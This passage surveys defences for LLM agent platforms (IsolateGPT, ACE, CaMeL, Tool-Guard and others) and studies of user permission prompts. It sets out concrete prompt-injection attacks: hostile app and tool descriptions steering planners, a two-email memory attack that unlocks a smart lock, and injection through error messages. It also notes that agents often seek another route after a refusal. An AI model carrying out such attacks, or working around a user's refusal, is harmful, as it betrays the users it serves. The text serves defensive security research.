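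How much this helps depends on how good the vetting is. A reviewer should catch a blunt order to exclude a rival. A description that calls QuickRide the most dependable source of fares in the city would be harder to reject, and it might also sway the planner's choice. Even a careful review gives no protection if the developer can change the description afterwards.

### Contamination between requests

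The three attacks above each affect one request. In November 2025, Ji, Wang and colleagues described an attack on IsolateGPT that carries over from one request to the next. Their paper, *Taxonomy, Evaluation and Exploitation of IPI-Centric LLM Agent Defense Frameworks*, reviews defences against indirect prompt injection (IPI) and examines why they fail. One reason is incomplete isolation, where hostile text reaches the planning model by a route the designers overlooked.

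Their example involves an email app and a smart lock, neither of them malicious. The attacker only has to send the user two emails. When the platform reads the first one for the user, the email spoke returns its text to the hub, where it becomes part of the planner's context. The text leads the planner to include the lock's unlocking function in a later plan, although the user has asked only to read mail. The second email contains an instruction to unlock the door. When the email spoke's model tries to follow it, the hub checks the action against its plan and allows it because the plan already includes the unlocking function.

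Because of the first email, the hub treats the attempt as expected. The same attempt would otherwise have conflicted with the plan and triggered a warning. A user who has learned to rely on these warnings would take their absence as a good sign.

The assumption about clean memory fails. LlamaIndex's version of the hub stores each response in its memory and gives that memory to the planner when the next request arrives. The hub's own code does not remove instructions in between, so an instruction planted in a response can reach the planner. In the full design, a model summarises the conversation, and it might happen to drop a planted instruction or might preserve it.

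Wu and colleagues' large test of IsolateGPT could not have revealed this problem, because they refreshed the system after each attack, which prevented one attack from influencing the plan for the next. The test is still good evidence that the check works when the plan is clean, since every permission request that an attack triggered came with a warning.

Ji and colleagues present a single case and explain that such a long sequence was impractical to test at scale. Their large benchmark runs did not expose this weakness. The attack works only if the user has connected a lock and has the platform read the two emails in order. These conditions make the lock example somewhat contrived, but an attacker could use the same route through memory against any app the user has installed.

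Hostile actions can also pass the check when the plan is reasonable. In another of their tests, a user asks the platform to refund $10 that a friend has just sent. The planner correctly decides to read the recent transactions and then send money. An instruction planted in the transaction data gets the spoke's model to send a different sum to the attacker's account. The check allows the transfer because sending money is in the plan. Ji and colleagues describe IsolateGPT as enforcing the order of the planned steps, whereas Li and colleagues say it keeps only the list of apps. Under either description, the plan doesn't specify who receives the money. The planner could hardly have specified this, because the friend's account details were in data it had not yet seen.

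### Whatever the planner reads can steer it

QuickRide's description changed the plan before anything ran, and the first email changed the plan for a later request. If Li and colleagues are right about the execution manager, an app's reply can also change a plan halfway through. In each case, someone other than the user wrote part of what the planning model read. Isolating the spokes from each other did not prevent this, because the text reached the model through channels the hub needs to operate. This is why Li and colleagues call the hub a central point of failure.

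Planted instructions can also reach a planning model through error messages. Ji and colleagues also tested CaMeL, a system designed to keep app outputs away from its planning model. That model writes a program, and other software runs it. In one test, the program failed to convert a restaurant review into a numerical rating. The error message quoted the review, which contained a planted instruction, and the system sent the message back to the planning model so that it could correct the program. The corrected version included a hotel reservation that the user had never requested.

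Ji and colleagues conclude that a bypass remains possible as long as the planning model is exposed to outside information. They also warn that complete separation could make agents much less useful and is often infeasible, for example in coding agents. These agents must read the files they change and the errors their programs produce, and an attacker may have written parts of either.

Builders who want to keep a hub like IsolateGPT's can narrow these channels. They can freeze each app's description at the version a reviewer approved, and have apps return numbers or dates instead of sentences wherever possible. They can also keep the apps' replies out of the planner's memory, which would have stopped the attack on the smart lock. But then the planner may lack the user's travel dates when asked to cancel the meetings. ACE limits the planner's input further by having it write the first plan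 from the user's request alone, but it does not currently support follow-up requests.

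## A hub that plans before it consults any application

In ACE, the model first writes what Li and colleagues call an abstract plan, using only the user's request and leaving a placeholder wherever the plan needs an app. The platform then turns this into a concrete plan by assigning an installed app to each placeholder, and the orchestrator runs it. ACE is named after these phases: abstract, concrete, execute.

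### Writing a plan without seeing the apps

A planner without a list of the installed apps might plan to use ones that don't exist. Most apps fall into broad groups, such as reading files, processing text or looking up data, and Li and colleagues use this to reduce the risk. A model can predict that the platform has some app for loading documents without being given the app's name or developer.

The abstract planner calls a language model twice. In the first call, the model invents the placeholders, or abstract apps, each with a name, a short description, and declared types for its inputs and output, but no code. In the second, it writes a program that uses them. The prompt, which Li and colleagues printed in an earlier version of their paper, includes an instruction not to invent an app for anything ordinary code can do, such as adding numbers.

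One of their examples is a request to load the document "file.txt" and summarise it. The model invents two abstract apps, DocumentLoader and TextSummarizer, and writes a plan like this one, shown without its type declarations:

```
doc = DocumentLoader("file.txt")
res = TextSummarizer(doc)
display(res)
return res
```

The plan is written in a restricted form of Python. It can use conditions and simple loops, but it cannot open files itself, run code it generates, or import any library except the one for mathematics. Every variable has a declared type, such as text or a whole number. These restrictions limit the damage a badly written plan can do and make the plan easier for other software to analyse.

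A plan written in advance can still branch on the data that apps return. Asked whether Bob and Alice live in the same city, the model wrote a program that looks up each person's identifier, location and city, then compares the two city names. If the program finds nobody called Bob, it reports this and stops. The model had to plan for both outcomes in advance because it never sees what the apps return.

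Some requests are too vague to plan from. For these, ACE has an optional context field in which a trusted source describes the environment and the general abilities the planner can expect. This field must not contain text from app descriptions or outputs. When Li and colleagues tested ACE on multi-step tasks, they wrote the field from the task descriptions, so the planner had some help. On a real platform, someone would have to write and maintain this text, and an operator who pasted in app descriptions would bring back the weakness ACE is meant to remove.

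### Matching placeholders to installed apps

To find an app for DocumentLoader, ACE compares its description with those of the installed apps. An embedding model turns each description into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. ACE discards every app whose numbers are too far from the placeholder's. A language model then checks, one app at a time, whether each remaining app can do the placeholder's job. For each app that can, the model also writes two short functions to translate the inputs and outputs. For example, a function may combine the plan's folder and file name into the single path the app expects.

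This model does read app descriptions, and QuickRide's may be hostile. But it reads QuickRide's description only when assessing QuickRide, so an instruction there to leave out MetroHail has no effect. The description could still cause the model to match QuickRide to a placeholder it doesn't fit. It might also influence the translation functions, since the same model writes them.

The matching prompt instructs the model to accept an app if at all possible and to reject it only if the two descriptions have completely different purposes. This leaves fewer requests without an app than a stricter prompt would, but it also makes it easier for an app with a vague description to get into a plan.

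When several apps fit the same placeholder, ACE compares the privileges that each possible plan needs, such as file or network access. For example, a user may have a drive app that needs file access and two text-summarising apps, one that works offline and one that needs the network. The plan with the offline app needs only file access, while the other plan needs both file and network access. ACE chooses the offline app because its plan needs a strict subset of the other plan's privileges.

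The rule can't rank a plan that needs files and the network against one that needs the network and system controls, because neither set of privileges contains the other. In such cases, ACE chooses at random. Li and colleagues suggest that a platform could also rank apps signed by trusted providers above the rest. That seems useful, because an app's privileges are a poor guide to its honesty. QuickRide needs no more access than MetroHail to quote a false fare, and a developer who wants their app to be chosen has a reason to request very little access.

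The fare example shows that a plan can depend on the wording of a request. When Li and colleagues ran their attacks against ACE, the user asked for fares from MetroHail and QuickRide by name, and the planner created a placeholder for each. If the user had asked only for the lowest fare, the planner might have created a single fare calculator. ACE would then have assigned one app to it, and the user would have seen one quote. The planning language has a function that returns every installed app that fits a placeholder, and the prompt recommends it when a request seems to need several apps, but the comparison then depends on whether the model uses it.

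### Running the plan

Once ACE has chosen the drive app and the offline summariser, it replaces the placeholders in the program with calls to the orchestrator. At the first call, the orchestrator gives the drive app access to files, passes it the name "file.txt", checks that the reply is text, and returns it to the program. It does the same for the summariser, but doesn't give it access to files. The program then displays the summary and ends.

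If someone has hidden an instruction in the document to email it to a stranger, nothing sends the email, because the program contains no call to an email app and no model reads the document to choose the next step. The summariser probably does use a language model to read the document, and that model might follow the instruction inside its own container or write a misleading summary. But it has no network access, so the worst it can do is return bad text.

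### Labels that limit where data may go

A fixed plan can still leak data if it sends private information to the wrong app. ACE checks for such leaks before it runs anything, using information-flow labels that determine where data may go. It follows a method that Dorothy Denning published in 1976.

Suppose the platform has three categories of sensitive data: medical, financial and personal. A label can be any combination of these, from none to all three, which gives eight possible labels. The symbol ⊑ means "may flow into". Data labelled {financial} may flow to an app cleared for {financial, personal}, but not to one cleared only for {personal}. The symbol ⊔ combines labels, so when a program combines financial and medical data, the result is labelled {financial} ⊔ {medical}, which is {financial, medical}. These labels form a lattice, which means that any two have a smallest label that covers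 both and a largest label that both cover.

Every app has a clearance, and the user gives the request itself a label. If a plan passes the values x₁ to xₙ to an app f, and L stands for the label of a value or the clearance of an app, the plan must satisfy this rule:

L(x₁) ⊔ … ⊔ L(xₙ) ⊑ L(f)

The app's output then takes the app's own clearance as its label, even if the inputs were harmless. Li and colleagues chose this cautious rule because an app may return private data that it already had, such as an access key. As a result, a broad clearance restricts where an app's output can go. If an app is cleared for all three categories, the plan can pass its output only to other apps cleared for all three.

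In one ACE example, a plan loads the user's bank details and emails them. The app that loads the details is cleared for financial data, but the email app is cleared only for personal data, so ACE rejects the plan and identifies the call that breaks the rule. It can then try other apps for the same placeholders. If no combination satisfies the rule, it stops with an error.

A loop can hide the same leak:

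```
a = ""
repeat 4 times:
    network_send(a)
    a = load_bank_details()
```

On the first pass through the loop, the program sends empty text and then stores the bank details in the same variable. On the second pass, it sends the bank details. A check that read the lines once from top to bottom would miss this. ACE analyzes the loop repeatedly, without running it, until the labels stop changing, and so it finds that financial data can reach the network.

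Conditions can leak data as well. A program might set a variable to "0" or "1" depending on the first character of a secret. Anyone who sees the variable then learns something about the secret, even though the program never copied it. ACE therefore adds the condition's label to every value the program sets inside the branch.

This analysis is possible because the whole program exists before any app runs, so ACE can follow every branch, including ones the program may never take. A platform that chooses each step after reading the last reply has no complete program to check. It can still check each call just before it happens, but by then earlier calls may have sent an email or made a payment. One drawback of checking in advance is that ACE rejects a plan with a leak in one branch even if the program would have taken the other.

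The check also depends on correct labels. Li and colleagues require the user to label every source of information as well as the request. If the user forgets to mark the bank records as financial, ACE will not detect that a plan emails them. Labelling everything as sensitive doesn't work well either, because every value in the plan inherits the request's label, and an overcautious label can rule out apps that the task needs. Most people would probably not maintain such labels by hand. Li and colleagues point to other work on inferring privacy settings from context, but a platform that inferred labels this way would again depend on a model's judgement.

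Even with correct labels, ACE offers no formal proof that data cannot leak. Li and colleagues acknowledge that Python is too complicated for one and suggest a purpose-built language as future work. They also point out that the orchestrator can't track the program's progress at run time. If faulty code in the program's container sent carefully constructed messages requesting app calls, the orchestrator could not check whether the plan included those calls at that point.

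It is also unclear what such a proof should show. One candidate is noninterference, which would mean that nothing an attacker receives depends on the user's data, whatever the attacker sends. An assistant that answers a stranger's meeting request fails this test if its reply reveals when the user is free. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) proposes a weaker definition for agents that plan first and act later. It compares the agent with a hypothetical one that has the same plan and controls, but whose model never follows instructions in untrusted text. The real agent is secure if it leaks only what the hypothetical agent would also leak. Under this definition, the assistant can tell the stranger when the user is free, but it fails if an injected instruction makes it add the user's passwords to the reply.

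### What a hostile reply can still do

In the ACE version of the fare attacks, QuickRide returned sentences where the plan required a number. The user saw MetroHail's correct fare and a type error next to QuickRide's name. This result is close to what Li and colleagues had wanted from IsolateGPT.

The program also stores each fare in its own variable and prints it next to the app's name, which protects the fares from one another even without the type check. If the plan had declared fares as text, QuickRide's sentences would have passed the check and appeared on the user's screen, but they could not have altered MetroHail's fare. The user might still have believed the sentences.

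A reply can also affect the outcome without breaking any rule. *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (2026) describes a similar design for agents that use websites. Untrusted data may fill in variables and select among branches the program already contains, but it may not add operations, branches or tasks. If a plan books whichever ride is cheaper, QuickRide can still win the booking by quoting $15 for a ride that costs $22. The platform cannot detect this under any planning architecture, because it has no independent source for QuickRide's true fare.

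The design does help with the subtler manipulation that Qu and colleagues describe, where irrelevant remarks sway a model's judgement. A program that compares two numbers isn't affected by remarks that rivals are unreliable. But some decisions can't be reduced to numbers. If the user asks which of two hotels has the friendlier reviews, the plan has to pass the reviews to an app that can interpret language, and a hotel that praises itself may benefit.

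A request can fail even when every app is honest, because the hub can match or translate a step incorrectly. In one test, the planner was asked to find the user's future flight and created a placeholder for finding future flights by origin, destination and date. The installed app searched existing reservations, which was what the user wanted, but the matching model rejected it because the descriptions seemed too different, and the request failed. Li and colleagues note that the user could have helped by giving more detail. In another test, ACE found the right Dropbox app, but the translation code looked for the file's size in the wrong part of the reply and crashed.

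A hostile app can also be a correct match for a request. In a test with planted attacker apps, Li and colleagues found that ACE occasionally called one because its description suited the request. They don't count this as a security failure, since the app was suitable for the task and the planted instruction hadn't influenced the choice. This is reasonable for a test of prompt injection, but it wouldn't reassure a user whose data went to the attacker's app. ACE protects the plan from apps and limits the data and privileges each app gets, but it can't distinguish an honest app from a hostile one when both suit the task.

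### Planners that still read descriptions

Other researchers also separate planning from untrusted data, but let the planner read app descriptions. This makes planning easier because the descriptions show which apps are available. The risk depends on whether the attacker can write a description.

In f-secure, a 2024 system by Wu, Cecchetti and Xiao, a planner produces structured steps from trusted input only, and software that follows fixed rules carries them out. A security monitor tracks labels and keeps untrusted data away from the planner. Li and colleagues group f-secure with systems that alternate between planning and execution, so it has no complete plan to check in advance. They find that it protects the plan and its execution in the weak threat model, where descriptions are honest, but not in the strong one, and that it doesn't protect the user's private data during execution in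 either.

CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues presented in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), is closer to ACE. Its planning model writes a Python program from the user's request and the list of available tools. When the program needs to interpret untrusted text, for example to find an address in an email, it sends the text to a second model, which has no access to tools and can only return data in a form the program specifies. A custom interpreter runs the program and attaches labels, called capabilities, to every value. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels of the inputs against security policies.

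CaMeL checks labels while the program runs, whereas ACE checks them beforehand. CaMeL's check can be more precise because the interpreter knows which values the program used. It can allow an email to a colleague and block the same email to a stranger, while an ACE clearance applies to the whole email app. Qu and colleagues rate CaMeL as fully protecting both the user's control over which actions the agent takes and the flow of data between tools. They add that it assumes honest tools and doesn't prevent text from biasing a model's judgement. The rating seems generous given the error-message attack that Ji and colleagues demonstrated.

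*PlanGuard* (2026) uses an isolated planner to check an ordinary agent. The agent reads everything and proposes actions. The planner reads only the user's instruction and the tool definitions, then lists the calls the request should need. PlanGuard compares each proposed call with this list. A second check allows for harmless differences, such as "last_week" versus "lastweek".

*Think Twice Before You Act* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) mainly studies attacks in which a hostile description of one tool causes the planner to misuse another. In the paper's example, the description of an account backup tool leads the planner to add a step that emails account details to the attacker before a bank transfer. The attack doesn't require the planner to call the backup tool, because the tool's description stays in the planner's context and can influence every step.

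The Tool-Guard defence keeps the tools in two lists. All of them start in the same list, so the planner initially reads every description, including the hostile one. When the planner proposes a call, a model checks two things before the call runs. It checks whether the call makes sense as the next step, given the user's request and the steps so far, and whether the inputs come from the request or from earlier tool outputs, so that an unexplained email address raises suspicion. Neither check uses the tool descriptions.

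If the email call fails a check, Tool-Guard moves the email tool to the second list, even though the tool is not malicious. It then queries the planner twice at each step, once with the descriptions from each list. The planner can now consider the email tool without reading the backup tool's description, so it is no longer prompted to send the account details. It can still send an email if the user asked for one. Each query also lets the planner answer that no tool is suitable. If both queries produce a usable call, Tool-Guard picks one by a fixed rule or at random.

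Shi and colleagues tested this on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 tasks in areas such as banking and travel, after planting hostile text in the descriptions of about 40% of the tools. With GPT-4o-mini as the planner, the attack succeeded in about 10% of tasks without a defence and about 0.8% with Tool-Guard, averaged over five runs. They also used automated methods to rewrite the hostile descriptions. The most effective method raised the success rate to about 15% without a defence and about 2% with Tool-Guard.

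The separate lists contribute less to security than isolated planning would suggest. They mainly help the agent finish its tasks while the checks stop attacks. When Shi and colleagues removed the lists and kept only the checks, the attack success rate stayed at 2.06%, but the share of tasks completed under attack fell from 59% to 27% because the planner kept proposing calls that the checks rejected. The full defence uses about 1.45 times as many tokens (the units of text that a model processes) and takes 3.7 times as long as running the agent without a defence.

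Tool-Guard probably wouldn't help MetroHail. If QuickRide's description causes the planner to leave MetroHail out, the remaining call to QuickRide fits the request and uses the addresses the user gave, so it should pass both checks. The experiments tested attacks that add harmful steps but none that remove legitimate ones. ACE handles omissions better because its planner decides what to call before any description can influence it.

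| Design | What the planner reads | What the platform enforces at run time | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACE | The request and an optional trusted note | The fixed program, data types and app privileges, after a label check in advance | Correct labels and sound matches |
| f-secure | The request, app descriptions and other trusted data | Fixed rules for each step, with a monitor that keeps untrusted data from the planner | Honest descriptions and formats |
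| CaMeL | The request and tool descriptions | The program, with a policy check on labelled data before each call | Honest tools and sound policies |
| Tool-Guard | The request, earlier outputs, and descriptions in two lists | Two checks by a model before each call | The checking model judges correctly |

### Requests that need a new plan

Some requests can't be turned into a program in advance. *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* gives the example of a user who asks the agent to find an email from the boss and do whatever it says. The email might ask for a report, a phone call or a payment, so the planner can't write the steps without reading it. But if the planner reads it, anyone who can impersonate the boss can control the plan. The paper sorts web tasks by whether the user's request determines the steps, and concludes that a fixed program can support many of them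 but not those where untrusted content supplies new tasks.

ACE's planner could write a program that displays the email, and the user could then make a new request. This is safe but leaves much of the work to the user. CaMeL can go a little further when the type of action is known. If the user asks the agent to pay the bill in an email, the program can include a payment step, and the second model can extract the amount and account number. CaMeL can't act on an open-ended instruction, because that would need a step the program doesn't contain.

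Even for the bill, *Architecting Secure AI Agents* (2026) points out that the recipient's details may appear only in the email or an attached invoice, so nobody can write a precise policy for the payment before the agent has read them. In another example, a user wants to pay Joe back for a bouquet, and the agent looks up the price online. A planted instruction on the web page could raise the amount without changing the plan. The paper argues that agents need to revise both plans and policies as they work, particularly in tasks like debugging, where each error determines what to try next. It describes doing this securely as an open research problem.

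One cautious approach is to write a new plan only after the old one fails. The compile-then-execute design for web agents sends its planner the existing program and a restricted error report, but no data from the website. This should block the attack through error messages that Ji and colleagues used against CaMeL. However, the planner has less information for fixing the problem, and a plan that runs without errors but doesn't achieve what the user wanted would never be revised.

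*Kaer* (2026) lets potentially malicious agents report why a step failed, but reduces each report to a narrow condition before the planner receives it. A booking agent, for instance, might be able to report only that a flight is full or a payment was declined. A hostile agent can lie about which of these happened and so trigger the wrong repair, but it can't write instructions to the planner. Kaer also limits the repairs so that each revised plan keeps the security guarantees of the original.

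*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) lets the planner read untrusted text as a last resort. The planner normally keeps such text in variables, which it can pass between tools without seeing the contents or send to a separate, quarantined model for processing. If this isn't enough, it can open a variable, but it must first record why it needs to and which later actions will then require the user's approval. It must also compare whether asking the user to vouch for the data once would cause fewer interruptions than asking them to approve each action. The agent can therefore read the boss's email and plan accordingly, as long as the user confirms the sensitive steps.

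## Passing data between applications and asking the user

In ACE, the plan passes values from one app to the next, and information-flow labels limit where each value may go. Apps never request anything from each other. IsolateGPT has no program that passes values between apps. If the email app needs the annual report partway through its work, it has to request the report from the cloud drive app, which has to reply. Wu and colleagues designed the inter-spoke communication protocol for these exchanges. It routes every message through the hub and asks the user to approve what software can't check.

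### Six steps to fetch a file

When the hub starts the email app's spoke, it gives the spoke a list of functions that apps on the platform can offer, such as web browsing or scheduling meetings. The list covers the whole app store so that a hostile app can't use it to learn which apps the user has installed and fingerprint the user by that combination.

When the spoke's model decides it needs a file, it sends a request to its operator. After that, only the operators exchange messages, and they contain no language model.

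| Step | Message | Format check | Consent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The email operator asks the hub for a function that retrieves files | – | – |
| 2 | The hub returns a temporary identifier for the drive app's spoke, with the formats for a request and a response | – | The user chooses if several apps fit or one has to be installed |
| 3 | The email operator sends the identifier, the function and the file name | Email operator, before sending | – |
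| 4 | The hub relays the request to the drive operator | Drive operator, on arrival | The user approves the relay |
| 5 | The drive operator returns the identifier and the file | Drive operator, before sending | – |
| 6 | The hub relays the response to the email operator | Email operator, on arrival | The user approves the relay |

Between steps 4 and 5, the model in the drive spoke uses the drive app to find the file. After step 6, the model in the email spoke receives it and continues with the email. The operators drop malformed messages without showing them to the user.

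The table follows the paper's written description rather than its diagram, which places consent at steps 1, 3 and 5. In both versions, the user approves the request and the file before either reaches the other app, but in the diagram the system also asks the user a question at step 1, even when only one app fits.

### What a format check can settle

Developers must declare the data types of the request and response for each function their app offers to other apps. Wu and colleagues assume that somebody reviews these declarations before the app is published.

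If the declared type is a date, the operator only has to check that the message is a valid date. A date cannot contain an instruction, so the most a hostile application can do is send a wrong one. The same applies to integers, which can also be limited to a permitted range. The check can't establish whether a value is true, as with QuickRide's false fare.

Wu and colleagues also include web addresses among the types that operators may be able to check without the user. This seems optimistic, because a valid address can contain private data in its path or lead to a page of hostile text. The operator would also need a list of permitted addresses.

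Format checks achieve very little with free text, because any sequence of characters is a valid string. Suppose the drive app returns the report with a note that a newer version is in another folder. The note may be helpful, or it may be an attempt to get the email app to attach a different document. A model has to read the note to use it, and reading it can influence the model. Wu and colleagues suggest that spokes could use tools such as Microsoft's AI Controller Interface, which force a model's output into a set structure. This would reduce malformed messages but wouldn't make the contents of a text field safer.

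Attaching a file doesn't require reading it, so the hub could give the email spoke a reference to the report, much as some planners pass variables between tools without reading their contents. The spoke's model would then never receive the report's text. IsolateGPT instead passes the validated response to the model. A reference would not be enough for an app that has to summarise the report.

IsolateGPT relies on the user to screen free-text messages because Wu and colleagues know of no foolproof way to detect malicious instructions automatically. This demands a lot of the user when the message is as long as an annual report.

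### Working with an unnamed partner

The temporary identifier in step 2 replaces the drive app's name, which keeps the email app from learning that name or the drive app's other functions. This protection is fairly weak, since a link to a stored file usually contains the storage provider's domain. The hub also records which spoke each identifier belongs to, so an app can't invent a collaboration that the hub never set up.

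Hiding names also changes how much apps can trust each other. Companies that exchange customer data normally know who they are dealing with, can refuse a partner and can complain if something goes wrong. In IsolateGPT, the hub or the user chooses the email app's partner, and the drive app can't identify the requester. If the file turns out to be forged, the email app's developer has only an expired identifier to cite in a complaint. Umar Iqbal, one of the designers, explained in Miller's *Traditional computer security principles can help develop secure agentic systems* that the platform informs the user that "the interfacing origin comes from a trustworthy component". The apps have to rely on the hub for that assurance.

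This is acceptable for an email attachment, which the user can open and check before sending, but it works less well for payments. If Travel Mate requests a payment function and receives the reply "paid", the reply passes the format check, but Travel Mate can't tell whether it came from the user's bank or from a hostile app that moved no money. If it issues the ticket, it may bear the loss. A payment app that receives an amount without the merchant's name can't screen the merchant for fraud or arrange a refund. A real travel company would probably confirm the payment through its own bank, outside the hub. The two sides would then learn each other's identities anyway, so the temporary identifier would protect very little.

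Medical data raises a similar problem. A diagnosis app might receive a blood test result as a valid number with no record of which laboratory produced it. A hospital app might have rules about who may receive records, but it can't apply them to an unnamed requester. It has to rely on the user to understand the request and on the hub to relay it to the right app. Neither app could detect a mistake by the hub.

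A hub could confirm relevant facts about a requester, such as that it is a licensed pharmacy, without naming it. It could also give both apps a signed record to use in a dispute. IsolateGPT does neither, and even if it did, the apps would still depend on the hub to check the facts.

### One-time, session and permanent grants

IsolateGPT asks the user for consent when it selects an app for a task, when apps receive data from each other, and when an app sends data to a remote server. The user can approve a single action, everything of that kind until the system shuts down, or everything until the user revokes the permission. If a request doesn't fit the hub's plan, the permission dialog shows a warning.

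Wu and colleagues recommend session grants for tasks with many small exchanges, such as an email app that checks the calendar several times while arranging a meeting. A permanent grant suits low-risk choices, such as a default map app. It can also cover all future exchanges between two particular apps, but this is riskier because either app may later be hacked or its developer may turn hostile.

Users can't give permanent permission for irreversible actions, such as sending an email or making a purchase. In the theft that Wu and colleagues demonstrated, even if the user had permanently allowed the email app to read from the drive, the platform would still ask the user before the stolen document was sent.

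The rule works only if the platform can identify irreversible actions. Developers can declare them, and reviewers can look for them before publication, but a hostile developer has reason to leave some out. Identifying them automatically from app descriptions is also unreliable. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) built a classifier that sorts tools by consequence, such as spending, sending or deleting. In a simulation where the user had forbidden one category of action, the classifier let through 14% of the tools in that category and blocked 4% of the others. Yan tested only ordinary descriptions, not deliberately misleading ones.

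A user who grants only one-time permissions could face about six questions for one email. The platform may ask before it passes data to the email app, selects a drive app, relays the request, relays the file, lets data go to a remote server, and sends the message.

Refusing to share data can also create extra work for the user. When the user in the flight example booked with Travel Mate, IsolateGPT tried to pass on their medical history along with their name and email address. Only the user's refusal prevented this, but it also withheld the name and email address, so the booking failed until the user typed them in. Wu and colleagues consider this extra effort necessary.

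### How well people judge permission prompts

Wu and colleagues did not test their permission dialogs on users. In the case studies, they assumed that the user would refuse any request that came with a warning. In the speed tests, the software granted every permission automatically. Most of the evidence on how people respond to such prompts concerns other agents, especially coding agents.

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, traditionally asked users before running commands or changing files. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approved 97% of these prompts. That figure alone doesn't show carelessness, because most commands are harmless. To test whether users would refuse a harmful one, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers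 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

Anthropic published these results to justify replacing the prompts with an automated reviewer. The testers also knew they were in a test environment, where a mistake would not harm them. People protecting their own files might well do better. The decline over a session is consistent with consent fatigue, in which people stop reading prompts after seeing too many, but some of it could come from differences between testers who had long sessions and those who had short ones.

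Fatigue also leads people to turn the prompts off. In Anthropic's data, a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks disabled. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents mishandling files and finds that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files. For example, approving a routine-looking prompt to run a setup script allows whatever code the script contains.

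In Yan's main experiment, which is closer to an agent platform, 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an assistant through a simulated day of emails and a trip to the airport. The assistant proposed 18 actions, and the user's tasks required 11 of them. The other seven, such as reading bank transactions to help with a travel budget, went beyond what the user had asked.

One group in Yan's study had to approve every action. They allowed 94% of the required actions but only 40% of the unrequested ones, so they clearly distinguished the two, and did so far better than Anthropic's testers. Yan's study used only 18 prompts, and each described the action in plain language, including the data, recipient or amount. The small number of prompts and the plain descriptions probably both helped, although the studies differ in too many other ways to be sure.

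In another group, participants first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 81% of the rules, although Yan had expected rules to be an appealing alternative to constant prompts. When the assistant then asked about unrequested actions, participants approved 67%. This figure leaves out the actions that "never" rules blocked, but that can't fully explain why it is high. When those actions are counted, 60% of the unrequested actions still went ahead, compared with 40% in the group that was asked about every action individually.

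Perhaps setting the rules made people feel they had already dealt with the risk. Yan's groups had only 34 to 44 people each, and some participants joined the rules group after random assignment had ended. The result is still a reason to doubt that session and permanent grants will solve consent fatigue, since these grants are also standing rules.

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) criticises permission prompts that ask only whether to allow an action, as in ChatGPT Actions and the default mode of the agent Manus. Users then have to guess what the action will do. Showing the raw command is more informative, but mainly for technical users. Users can instead approve a whole plan at once, an approach the paper associates with ACE and the coding agent Devin.

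Anthropic's data offers some support for this. Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code showed them, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. They probably rejected many of those plans for their quality, not their safety, but the rejections suggest that people read plans. In the email example, the hub could show one summary naming the file, the recipient and both apps instead of asking about each relay. It would need to ask again if something changed along the way.

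People may also approve prompts they have read and dislike. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, attributes some repeated approvals to habit or delivery pressure. It also notes that agents often look for another route after a refusal. Refusing one request may therefore not be enough if the user objects to the purpose of the action and not just the particular permission.

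### Letting software decide

In *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), Michael and Roesner reviewed five commercial agents and found that the only alternative to frequent prompts was often an automated reviewer, over which users had little or no control. They argue that researchers have proposed better options that these products don't use.

*Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025), written by IsolateGPT's designers and a new co-author, supports automating permissions as long as the automation follows each user's own preferences. It argues that the two methods phones use don't suit agents. Asking at installation fails because the platform can't determine which data it needs until it has a request. Asking each time constantly interrupts the user, which defeats the purpose of delegating the work.

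They first studied how people make these decisions. They recruited 205 people in the United States to train an imaginary assistant by answering 20 questions about sharing data with apps. Five of the questions included data the app didn't need. Every question came with a warning that the assistant or the app might be collecting too much.

No participant got every decision right, and only 18.7% made the right choice for at least 90% of the data types. Participants shared too much far more often than too little. When they mistakenly believed an app needed the data, they shared it about 78% of the time. They were more careful with sensitive information, and withheld social security numbers 46% of the time even though the app needed them.

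The researchers then built a permission assistant to predict each user's answers. It gives a language model, OpenAI's o3-mini, the user's past decisions, some demographic details and the user's stated attitudes to privacy. A separate method, collaborative filtering, adds suggestions based on people who made similar choices. To test the assistant, the researchers repeatedly hid a fifth of the questions and compared its predictions with the users' answers.

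It predicted 85.1% of the answers correctly. When the researchers accepted only its most confident predictions, accuracy rose to 94.4%, but these covered just 26% of requests, so the user would still have to decide the rest. With no record of the user's past decisions, accuracy was 66.9%. Always predicting approval would have been slightly more accurate, since 69% of the answers in the data were approvals. A history of one to four earlier queries raised accuracy to 77.7%.

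These scores also leave out the hardest cases, because the test used only answers of "always share" or "never share". In more than half of the decisions about data that an app needed, participants wanted the assistant to ask again next time. They may not have had a fixed preference to predict, like the participants who chose "ask" in Yan's study.

The assistant would have shared 15% of the data that users never wanted to share, which is a lot for a system meant to protect privacy. It would also have withheld 15% of the data that users were happy to share, causing tasks to fail. It was right about payment details only 59% of the time, mostly because it would have blocked 87.5% of the requests that users would have allowed. For employment details, it would have shared 29% of what users wanted to keep private.

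A correct prediction means only that the assistant matched the user's choice, so someone who routinely shares too much would train it to do the same. Nobody in this evaluation tried to mislead the assistant, as a hostile app would. The researchers present the assistant as a proof of concept and expect a finished system to ask the user whenever it is unsure.

Claude Code's automated reviewer, called auto mode, assesses whether an action is safe and within the user's request. Anthropic made it the default for new sessions on several plans in August 2026. In the experiment with professional testers, it blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, while the testers blocked 13.6%, and its performance didn't decline over a session.

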